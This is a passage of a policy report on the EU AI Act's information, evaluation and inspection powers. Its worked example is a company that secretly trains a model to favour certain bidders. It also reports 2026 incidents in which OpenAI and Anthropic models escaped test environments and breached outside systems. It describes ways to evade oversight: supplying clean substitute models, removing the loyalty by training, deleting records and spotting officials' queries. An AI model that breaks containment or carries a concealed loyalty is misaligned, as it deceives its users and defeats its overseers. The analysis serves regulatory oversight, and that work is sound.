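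Article 101 sets no lower maximum fine for providers that fail to comply with information requests, although Christoph (2026), in the Lawfare article *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. Those figures match the ones in Article 99 for companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify products.

For a provider with a turnover of €5 billion, the true maximum is €150 million, while the mistaken one is €50 million. If the cap were lower for refusing to answer, a company with a serious breach to hide could save money by refusing. The single cap avoids this because the maximum fine is the same for both.

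Article 101 refers in passing to a "periodic penalty payment" but neither creates one nor sets a rate, so a company that delays its answer does not incur a daily penalty. Many other regulators can charge a company for each day it fails to answer.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it later finds that it relied on misleading information, which is a useful safeguard against concealment.

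### Whether the August letters were binding

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. To a competition lawyer, that title suggests that a reply is optional, because in competition cases only a formal decision compels one. The Commission can still fine a company that gives a misleading answer to a simple request.

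Article 91 does not divide requests into those two kinds. A provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said requests for information would "become mandatory" from August.

Article 75a of the AI Act provides for simple requests, but it concerns AI systems rather than models. The August letters went to providers of general-purpose models, and Mätzler notes that some contained extra questions about Article 55, which applies only to models. So the letters were very probably binding. The legal basis printed in each letter would settle the point. A recipient could argue that the Commission chose a label associated with voluntary answers, but this argument looks weak against the wording of Articles 91 and 101.

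### The first requests

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had got out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic revealed the first three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had told the Commission privately before going public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally".

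The AI Office sent its letters on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients. It described the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation, and its spokesman said they mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

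Accounts differ on whether every company got the same letter. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays Virkkunen's interview with Euractiv, describes one set of questions about security for selected developers of the most advanced models and another about copyright for more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said that some advanced developers got no security questions because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. The figure of 30 therefore probably overstates how many companies had to explain their safety practices.

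The requests to the most advanced developers covered three topics:

- Security, including whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of, and what stops people or other AI systems from stealing a model.
- External evaluation, meaning what access outside testers get and what the developer does with their safety recommendations.
- Monitoring of how people use the models after release.

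These are sensible questions after a summer in which AI agents escaped. But the example company could answer all of them truthfully, and perhaps impressively, without revealing anything about its chief executive. Security that keeps a thief out of its data centre does not help against an engineer carrying out the chief executive's wishes.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the two summer incidents, because it judged the documents they had already provided voluntarily insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeated the details. Both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, so even a developer that volunteers the main facts may leave out some that a regulator wants.

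In November the office followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarised, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Of the Commission's known questions, this is the closest to one about concealed behaviour.

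On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies, according to The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). This was still the position on 6 December. The replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much more the companies disclosed under compulsion than they had volunteered.

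Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can use all its information powers before it opens formal proceedings, which are a step towards a possible fine. It can also order urgent interim measures before opening proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market.

### The dispute over research and testing

Both summer incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to them.

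The text more plainly supports the companies' reading. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before its provider places it on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market" such models in the Union, as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). On this reading, an agent's escape from a laboratory may violate other laws, such as those on hacking, but the AI Act does not yet apply to its developer in respect of that model.

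The case for the Commission starts with Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, a duty that would be odd if the Act applied only after release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to The Next Web.

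The Commission could also argue, though not very convincingly, that the exclusion in Article 2 does not apply because the escape was testing in real-world conditions. The escape did reach Hugging Face's servers, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and neither company intended its model to attack anyone.

A recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, indicates that the duties should not apply to a provider's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and when people's rights are not affected. A company could rely on this for a model that sorts its own paperwork. It would have more trouble doing so for a model that helps train the models it sells, or for an agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal while OpenAI was running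 it internally.

The Commission's position seems strong when the developer later sells the tested model or a close descendant of it, and weak when the model is only ever used inside the company. This distinction matters more for punishing an incident than for requesting information about it, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, and how they contain models during tests bears on whether their risk assessments for those products are sound. A company that refused to reply would have to show that the information was unnecessary even for judging those assessments.

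### A request to the example company

The example company has less to gain from this dispute, because its altered model is on sale. The technical documentation has to describe how the company trained the model that customers now use, even if the engineers made the change during development, before release.

Suppose the AI Office asks only for the technical documentation, and the safety team sends a careful file that omits the alteration. Article 101 deals with this false answer better than a rule against knowing lies would, because it makes the company liable and covers negligence. The signer's good faith is therefore not a complete defence, and the chief executive's knowledge of the alteration would probably make the company's breach intentional. However, the officials would have no reason to think that anything is missing.

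A better request would ask for a list of every training run after the first large one that contributed to the model on sale, with the data files used, the person who started each run and the person who approved it. Officials could write this without suspecting a hidden loyalty, and it would cover both the engineers' file and the training record. Somebody would have to falsify the list to keep the loyalty secret, which is riskier than leaving a paragraph out of a report. The falsified list might also be inconsistent with the saved weights. Each run starts from one saved copy of the weights and ends with another, so if the last listed run ends with weights that differ from those on sale, a run is missing. Checking this requires access to the saved copies, which Article 92 may provide.

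The messages are harder to obtain. The Commission would need a reason to request the chief executive's correspondence with four particular engineers, and it has none before the list arrives. If the list showed a run with no recorded approval, that would be a reason. A tip would provide one sooner, and since August people working with providers have been able to submit tips through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

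Each letter also alerts the company, which then has until the deadline to search its own files and choose what to send. During that time, the people with the most to lose may still have access to the originals. Deleting messages that officials had requested would be a further breach, but officials could act on it only if they discovered that the messages had existed.

The threat of a fine may do little to deter the man who gave the order. The company, with a turnover of €5 billion, would risk a fine of up to €150 million for a false answer. If he put the chance of discovery at one in twenty, the expected fine would be at most €7.5 million. The company would pay any fine, as Article 101 does not provide for fining him personally.

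A company can make questions less likely by signing the Code of Practice. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and must give more detail, as Christoph explains. This is a reasonable way to reward cooperation, and it saves work for the AI Office, where, according to Agence Europe, only 40 of 140 staff were working on AI safety before the powers took effect. But a dishonest company could sign the Code, file its reports on time and attract fewer questions than an honest competitor that had refused to sign.

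## European Union: compelled access to the model itself

The developer supplies everything the Commission gets under Article 91. Under Article 92, officials or outside experts can test the model themselves, which helps when the developer's own staff are misinformed. If the example company handed over the right weights, they would contain the alteration whatever its safety team believed.

### When the AI Office can start an evaluation

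The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to assess its provider's compliance with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel.

The compliance ground works badly against concealment. The office has to ask for information first, which warns the company, and the Act does not define "insufficient". A refusal or an evasive reply would qualify, but a complete reply that is false looks sufficient. Officials could argue that no document can establish whether a description of fine-tuning is accurate, so the information stays insufficient until somebody tests the model. That is a fair reading, but it would mean the condition is almost always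 met, and a court might want the office to identify a particular gap.

The office can use the systemic-risk ground without an earlier request. The words "in particular" make a panel alert one route among several, so the office can also act on a tip, a news report or its own suspicion. Christoph's description, which ties the ground to a panel alert, is therefore too narrow. Officials would still face the problem of scale noted earlier, though it would be easier to handle if many ministries used the model.

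On either ground, the office must first consult the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative. The Board gives an opinion but cannot veto the plan. However, 27 governments may learn of the plan through the consultation, and one of them may be a customer of the developer or on good terms with its chief executive.

Under Article 88, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, national market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers. Companies that build products on a model can also prompt the Commission to act by lodging complaints about the model's provider. A firm selling procurement software built on the example company's model might be the first to notice that one bidder does unusually well.

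As with Article 91, the office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, in this case about its internal testing and safeguards. The office would do better to skip this step with a developer it suspects of hiding something.

### The scientific panel's alert

The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and reasons.

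The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert, so 31 of the current 60 would have to agree. Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter, and it can extend that time by asking the panel for more information. A recital in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" act, and the article prevails over the recital.

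This procedure suits a risk that many experts can observe, such as a new model with alarming hacking skills, but it works poorly for a confidential tip about one company. Panel members sign confidentiality declarations, but if a tip could be traced to one of four engineers, each additional reader increases the danger to its author. Three members can ask for a hearing with outsiders, but the panel's secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded.

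The panel also has limited access to company documents. A third of the members can authorise a colleague to ask the Commission to make an Article 91 request. If the Commission agrees, only that colleague and up to two others may read the answer, so most of the people voting on a later alert might not have seen the documents it was based on.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Regulation 2026/1755, the implementing regulation on evaluations, elaborates on that phrase. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

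To get access, the European Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components, conditions and deadline. The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and it may include:

- programming interfaces and internal access
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, which would presumably cover reading the model's internal activity and changing it to see how the answer changes
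- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

Under the regulation, access is "not limited to" what employees have, so a provider cannot refuse to provide a tool merely because none of its staff use it. The provider must also remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

The decision can also set minimum requirements for speed and volume. A slow interface can make a search impractical even if no one refuses access. At one conversation a second, the two-million-conversation search described earlier would take 23 days of continuous testing.

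The Commission may require the provider to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. With logging on, the example company's engineers could read the officials' questions and see whether they were close to finding a problem. The engineers could also identify the officials' account and send its questions to a copy of the model without the problem. The regulation does not explain how officials would confirm that logging is off. Officials would also need to keep careful records of their tests, because the provider could dispute the results in court and there would be no provider logs of the tests to settle the dispute.

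Running the weights on the Commission's own computers would solve the logging problem, but a frontier model needs a lot of expensive hardware, and its weights are among the most valuable things anyone could steal from the company. A provider could reasonably argue that officials should work on its premises or through a secure connection instead, but the company would then control the machines.

Most of this breadth was already in the draft that the Commission opened for comment in March. The draft covered interfaces, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Providers gained some time to defend themselves, as the minimum period for answering preliminary findings rose from 14 days in the draft to 21.

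As with a request for information, no judge has to approve the decision in advance. A provider can challenge it in the EU courts but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends it. A provider could argue that an implementing regulation cannot add to the Act, which provides only for access to the model. This argument looks weak for weights, because the weights are the model, but somewhat stronger for hosting infrastructure, which also carries other products and customers' data. A provider that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that ignores a request for information.

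### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to conduct an evaluation on its behalf. It normally chooses them through an open call, and it may keep a standing list and pick from it without a further procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire evaluators under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. Direct appointment is presumably the fastest route.

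In judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments as an evaluator, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A past contract does not automatically exclude anyone. This flexibility is probably necessary because organisations that have tested frontier models have mostly done so by agreement with developers, as METR did with Anthropic, so the most experienced candidates will often have ties to declare. Panel members face stricter rules. Throughout their two-year term, they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

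Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security measures that the Commission has assessed. The provider may object to an expert, but this can end the appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the criteria. This standard makes it hard for a provider to remove a capable evaluator by objecting.

### Interim measures

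The Commission can order interim measures before formal proceedings only if there is a prima facie finding of an infringement and the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A prima facie finding means that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. The text's only example of such a measure is keeping a model off the market.

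An order not to delete anything would help officials more against concealment. The example company could destroy the saved copies of its model, the training record and the messages in an afternoon. The regulation contains no separate power to freeze evidence. Its wording on interim measures is open-ended, so the Commission could try to use them to preserve evidence, but it would have to show an urgent danger and an apparent infringement when it had only a suspicion.

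After an evaluation, the Commission can use its stronger powers under Article 93, which Christoph explains allow it to require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a provider's promises legally binding, which closes the matter without a formal finding of infringement. Settling a case this way is sensible for an accident but not for a model's hidden loyalty, because the public might never learn who ordered it.

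### What the regulation leaves open

The regulation's list omits several kinds of evidence that would help most against a hidden loyalty. The table separates what the wording supports from what officials would have to infer.

| What officials may want | Closest wording in the regulation | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, source code, hosting infrastructure | Named in Article 2 | Explicit, if appropriate to the evaluation |
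| Permission to train the model further as a test | Modifying the system's state; employees' levels of access | A strong inference |
| Earlier saved copies | "All the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs | A reasonable inference |
| Training data | "Components"; "all the elements" | A weak inference |
| Training records | Source code; employees' levels of access | A weak inference |
| Staff's messages | None | No basis |
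| Proof that the supplied model is the one on sale | The ban on constraints that impede an evaluation | No duty to prove it, but officials can check |

The sentence is about access to a general-purpose AI model, so a court would probably not let the Commission use it to access the company's data store or email. That probably applies even to the reference to employees' access, which looks like the broadest wording because some employees can open the training data and the records of every run.

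The case for compelling access to earlier copies of a model is stronger, because the Commission's guidelines for providers treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its first large training run as part of one lifecycle. On that view, a copy from halfway through post-training is an earlier state of the same model. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the regulation does not require developers to keep earlier copies.

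The Act does not define "source code". If the term covers the training programs and their history, it could lead officials to the engineers' file, because the programs that run post-training usually specify which data files to load, and developers normally record who changed each program and when. But a provider could offer only the code that runs the finished model.

The simplest way around most of these gaps is to send an Article 91 request for the training data and records alongside the access decision. The Commission could then check the records against the model.

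### Whether the supplied model is the one on sale

An evaluation is of little use if the company supplies a different model from the one its customers use. Doing so would break the law, because the decision covers the model concerned, but the regulation has no procedure for detecting a substitute.

Officials could check whether the supplied weights are the ones used to serve customers by comparing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it changes if even one number in the file changes. If the hash of the supplied weights matches the hash of the weights on the machines that serve customers, the two files are the same. Access to hosting infrastructure is valuable for this check. However, developers often serve compressed versions of a model, run several versions at once and spread them over many data centres, some of them rented. A mismatch may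 therefore have an innocent explanation, and officials can confirm a match only for the machines that the company chose to show them.

Officials could also open ordinary customer accounts, without telling the company, and put the same questions to the supplied copy and to the public service. This needs no legal power at all. It works well when the two models differ often, but badly when they differ only in rare circumstances. If they give noticeably different answers to a share *q* of all questions, the chance that *n* random questions include at least one of these is

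1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If two models differ on one question in 100,000, a set of 10,000 questions has less than a 10% chance of including one where they differ. Officials would need about 300,000 questions for a 95% chance. They could also miss the difference, because a single model often answers the same question in different ways. The comparison is much more sensitive if the interface shows the probability of each possible next word, since even a small change to the weights usually shifts those probabilities slightly.

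Neither check would catch every scheme. A company can add hidden instructions to customers' questions, or send some customers to another model, without changing the weights that officials examine. The company in the example altered the weights, so a genuine copy of them would contain the loyalty. A company that planned its scheme with the regulation in mind might put the loyalty elsewhere.

### Staff, budget and the first evaluation

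The AI Office's safety unit would do most of this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit's staff at 36 in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a September New York Times report that the unit had about 40 people and that the office was still building the technical expertise it needs. The European Commission's website lists more than 125 staff in six units for the whole office, compared with the 140 mentioned earlier.

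Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Cybersecurity expertise is useful in a year when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, but finding a hidden loyalty in a model takes a different skill, closer to that used in the auditing experiments described earlier. Mätzler notes that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

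Public budget figures are older. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the AI Office had €46.5 million in 2025, less than half of the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with. At least two of the office's staff left for the British institute that year. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. According to Christoph, the advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that even fewer people outside the office are qualified to evaluate frontier models.

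With these numbers, the office can probably run one or two thorough evaluations at a time. The British sandbagging exercise took six weeks of one person's working time. A serious evaluation of a frontier model would take longer and might well involve a dispute over access. The office could not routinely do this for each of the more than 30 companies that received letters in August.

There is no public sign that any Article 92 evaluation has begun. The Next Web reported on 6 December that the Commission had still only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), which summarises the Board's November meeting, mentions a discussion of incidents but no consultation on an evaluation. The Commission's page about the panel, whose members it appointed only in June, lists no qualified alert. This evidence is not conclusive,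 because the Board could have given its opinion in writing and an alert could be confidential. According to Uuk, The Future Society and its partners used a November letter to EU leaders to ask the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines.

### An evaluation of the example company

Suppose the example company answers an Article 91 request with a list of its training runs, and one run has no recorded approval. The company explains that somebody forgot to fill in a form. The AI Office has a specific gap in its information, so it can use the compliance ground to start an evaluation. If the engineers had also invented an approval, the list would have looked complete and the evaluation might never have started.

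After consulting the Board, the Commission drafts its decision. A request for access must state its purpose and reasons, which is more than Article 91 requires for documents. The chief executive will know what to hide if the decision mentions procurement, but a court may annul a decision that is too vague. A reasonable middle course is to say that the Commission wants to check the technical documentation's account of fine-tuning, and to cite the run that had no approval. The Commission should ask for the weights of the model on sale, every saved copy since the first large training run, permission to train the copies further, access to the serving machines and an end to logging.

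The decision then goes to the people who legally represent the company, presumably including the chief executive. He has until the deadline to respond, and the Commission can extend that deadline if the company gives good reasons. The job of preparing the files may fall to one of the four engineers, because they know that part of post-training best. They have several options:

- They could supply the genuine model and hope that nobody finds the loyalty.
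- They could supply a copy from before their alteration.
- They could quickly train the loyalty out of the model on sale and supply the result. Customers would then get an honest model, but the officials would examine one that no longer contains the evidence.

The evaluation is most likely to succeed if the company supplies genuine copies from before and after the unexplained run. Officials would ask both copies many kinds of questions, including comparisons of bids, and look for subjects on which the answers had shifted. They would not need to guess the chief executive's interest at the outset. If bid comparisons stood out, they could look up the bidders that had gained and then swap the names. A tip naming the firm would let them start with the name swap, using ordinary accounts on the public service before the company knew about the evaluation. They would then have a dated record of the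 live model's behaviour, and if the company later supplied a clean copy, that copy would itself become evidence.

A clear result would show that the model favours a firm and that the change began with a particular training run, so the company's description of its fine-tuning was false. Proving intent would still require the messages, which Article 92 does not cover.

A false all-clear could also arise if officials never tried a procurement question, if the model recognised the test, or if the "before" copy already contained the alteration. Substitution is the most damaging possibility, because even good tools cannot find a hidden loyalty in a model that lacks it. Suppose an official starts with a 10% suspicion, and access to earlier copies gives a 50% chance of exposing a real loyalty. A clean result then lowers the suspicion to about 5.3%. If a developer with something to hide would supply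 a clean substitute 80% of the time, and officials could not tell, the real detection rate falls to 10%. The same clean result then lowers the suspicion only to about 9.1%. On these invented numbers, officials would gain more from checking which model they had than from improving their tests.

The company would also benefit, because it could tell customers that the Commission had examined its model and found nothing. But that outcome would not be legally final. The Commission has five years from the day the conduct stops to impose a fine. Each new request for access or information restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. If one of the engineers came forward three years later, the Commission could still act, but the company might by then have deleted the copies the Commission needed.

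## Unannounced inspection of company premises

Under Articles 91 and 92, the example company gets a letter and a deadline, which gives people with something to hide time to act. An unannounced inspection gives them much less time. EU competition officials have carried out such inspections for decades, mostly at companies they suspect of running cartels. Under EU AI law, the Commission can make unannounced inspections for AI systems, such as a chatbot, but it has no express power to enter a building to examine the general-purpose model inside the chatbot.

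### Inspection of systems but not of models

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models lets the Commission request information, evaluate a model and order the provider to act. Recital 164, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes the same powers and does not mention premises. The Commission can demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but this means connecting to a machine rather than entering the company's premises. EU courts treat entry into business premises as an interference with fundamental rights, so they would probably not infer a right of entry from such general wording.

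The rules on AI systems borrow from product safety law, under which national market surveillance authorities check goods on sale. According to Orrick (2024), the original AI Act already gave the AI Office the powers of such an authority, including site inspection, where one company had developed both the model and the system. But the Act included little detail on how the office should use them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, added a procedure in a new Article 75a. During the negotiations, national governments gave inspectors powers comparable to those in competition law, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

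Article 75a permits unannounced inspections by referring to Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, though it does not use the word "unannounced" itself. In the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024), point (d) of Article 14(4) grants the power to carry out "unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products", and point (e) allows entry to obtain evidence.

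A law that authorises unannounced inspections can hardly require advance warning of them, but a company might still object that it had a right to be heard first. Article 18 of the same regulation gives a business at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a "measure, decision or order", and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* includes a recital that these rights should apply to providers of AI systems. Article 18 does make an exception for urgency, so the office should record in its decision why evidence might disappear if it waited.

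According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include AI for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The example company's own chatbot is covered. If another firm builds procurement software on the same model, a national authority supervises that firm. The authority can make its own unannounced inspections, but the engineers' data file would not be at that firm's office.

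### Before the visit

Article 75a of the AI Act lets the AI Office open a formal investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a provider has broken the Act. The office must notify the company when it opens an investigation, but it can use its powers before then, on its own initiative or after a complaint. If a developer may be hiding something, the office should inspect before it opens the investigation.

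The article sets no level of suspicion for an inspection and requires only that it be necessary for the AI Office's tasks. In practice the office needs good grounds, because EU courts have annulled competition inspections whose grounds were weak or badly documented. In *Casino* (2023), the Court of Justice annulled inspection decisions because the Commission had not properly recorded the interviews on which it had based its suspicions. That duty to record came from competition rules, but if one of the four engineers telephoned the AI Office, an official would still be wise to record the call properly.

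The office must inform the market surveillance authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is located. Article 75a sets no minimum notice for this, so a call on the morning of the inspection would apparently be enough. A leak is still possible, but less likely than when the office consults 27 governments before an Article 92 evaluation.

In some countries officials also need a judge's authorisation, and the office may seek one as a precaution where it is not required. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask why the office suspects an infringement and how serious it would be. The judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the office's file. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the legality of the office's decision, and it normally does so after the visit. If the company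 wins there, the office will probably be unable to use what it found.

### At the premises

On arrival, officials must explain the subject and purpose of the investigation, the possible fines and the right to go to court. They may then:

- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the Union
- examine books, data and other material on any storage medium
- take copies
- ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers
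- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

The power to question staff adds the most to Article 91, which applies only to the company. Officials could ask an engineer to say who started a particular training run before the chief executive could suggest an answer. The engineer might decline to reply, and would have good reason to if they had helped to rig advice on public contracts. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice recognised an individual's right to silence in an investigation that could lead to punitive penalties.

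Officials cannot read the records of thousands of training runs in a day. In *Nexans* (2020), the court allowed competition inspectors to copy data and finish examining it in Brussels, and the AI Office could reasonably claim the same power. But its officials may search only for material related to the inspection's stated subject. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the court annulled two later inspections because the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion before the first one, so they had not found the evidence on that subject by chance.

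Article 75a also lets the office order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. The model chapter does not include this power. An order sent in advance would alert the company, so officials should deliver it when they arrive. They can seal a filing cabinet or a server room, but a seal does not stop an administrator in another country from deleting files. Staff can also delete messages while inspectors are in the building. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor during a competition inspection. The inspectors noticed the deletion and recovered the messages.

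### Refusal, delay and lies

If somebody obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help, with the police if appropriate. The company also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The office can add daily penalties until the company submits, which the model chapter does not allow. The cap in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day, which most sensibly means 5% of an average day's turnover. For a company with a yearly turnover of €5 billion, that is about €685,000 a day. The penalties would take about seven months to reach the €150 million maximum fine, so a rich company could afford to hold out for a while, and using the police would be more effective.

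Misleading the office in reply to a request for information carries a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whereas a prohibited practice under Article 5 carries a maximum of €35 million or 7%. A company with a turnover of €5 billion would therefore risk €50 million for lying and €350 million for the practice that the lie concealed. This gives companies an incentive to lie under the rules for systems, but not under the rules for models, which set a single cap on fines.

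### Which rule a hidden loyalty would break

The office can use Article 75a only if it has in mind a breach that concerns the AI system. The Act does not ban hidden loyalties by name. The nearest rule is the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), which applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

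The example company's chatbot meets much of this test. It gives a ministry biased advice that looks neutral, as the chief executive intended. An official who relies on the advice may choose a bidder that an unbiased comparison would have ranked second. The word "purposefully" also distinguishes this case from accidental bias in the training data, although officials would need the messages to prove the purpose.

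The harm is harder to establish. Under a recital in the Act, significant harm includes important adverse effects on financial interests, so a ministry that overpays by several million euros has a fair argument. But the article refers to harm to a person or a group of persons, and it is unclear whether a ministry or a losing company counts. Taxpayers are a group of persons, but each of them loses very little. If the chatbot biased the award of a hundred small contracts, the company would argue that none of the harms was significant. The office could reply that the harms all came from one technique and should be counted together. Neither argument has been tested in court.

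Other provisions help less. Article 50 requires a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, which the example company does. The stricter duties for high-risk systems cover data quality, logging and documentation. These would be very useful to an inspector, but public procurement is not on the list of high-risk uses. Systems intended to influence elections are on the list, so a chatbot trained to favour a politician might qualify. The high-risk duties will not apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027.

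Inspectors who enter because of the chatbot may also learn about the model. Information collected under Article 75a can be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which includes the model chapter. A training record copied during a lawful inspection of the chatbot could therefore help to prove that the model's technical documentation was false. The office should base its inspection decision on the suspected deception and state that the investigation covers how the chatbot came to give such advice. The training records then fall within the stated subject, and officials avoid the mistake in *Deutsche Bahn*. Article 75a's limit on use would apparently also stop the office from giving the messages to prosecutors for a fraud case.

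The inspection power is less suited to the incidents of summer 2026, because they happened during tests that the Act may not cover. No inspection under Article 75a has been publicly reported.

### Premises and records outside the Union

Officials may enter only premises in the Union. The older wording in Regulation 2019/1020 covers any premises that a business "uses" for its trade, which could include a rented data centre, but Article 75a covers premises "of the operator concerned". According to a recital, the AI Office may not use a related general power to avoid limits that the Omnibus has set on a specific one. Officials may therefore be unable to enter a cloud company's data centre, even if the developer's model runs there.

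Many frontier developers train their models in the United States and have offices in Europe mainly for sales, policy and legal work. Inspectors might find few paper records at such an office, but its computers connect to the company's systems elsewhere. In 2024 the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under the EU's law on foreign subsidies, and demanded employees' mailboxes stored on servers in China. The President of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand. The ruling was interim and did not concern AI law, but it suggests that a company active in the EU cannot block an inspection simply by keeping its records abroad.

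Officials would still need somebody at headquarters to open the mailboxes. By then the people there would know about the visit and would have a few hours without anyone from the Commission watching them.

### Proposals for inspecting AI developers

Several recent proposals would give outsiders more access than this. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would limit the scale of AI training and provide for challenge inspections, in which inspectors investigate suspected violations. Such inspections are better suited to finding undeclared computers than to finding a few thousand slanted conversations.

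*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent ways for governments to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI work. Three use security features in chips or monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Hardware records might show that the example company had left a training run off its list, but not who asked for the run. A small post-training run is also easy to overlook because it uses little computing power.

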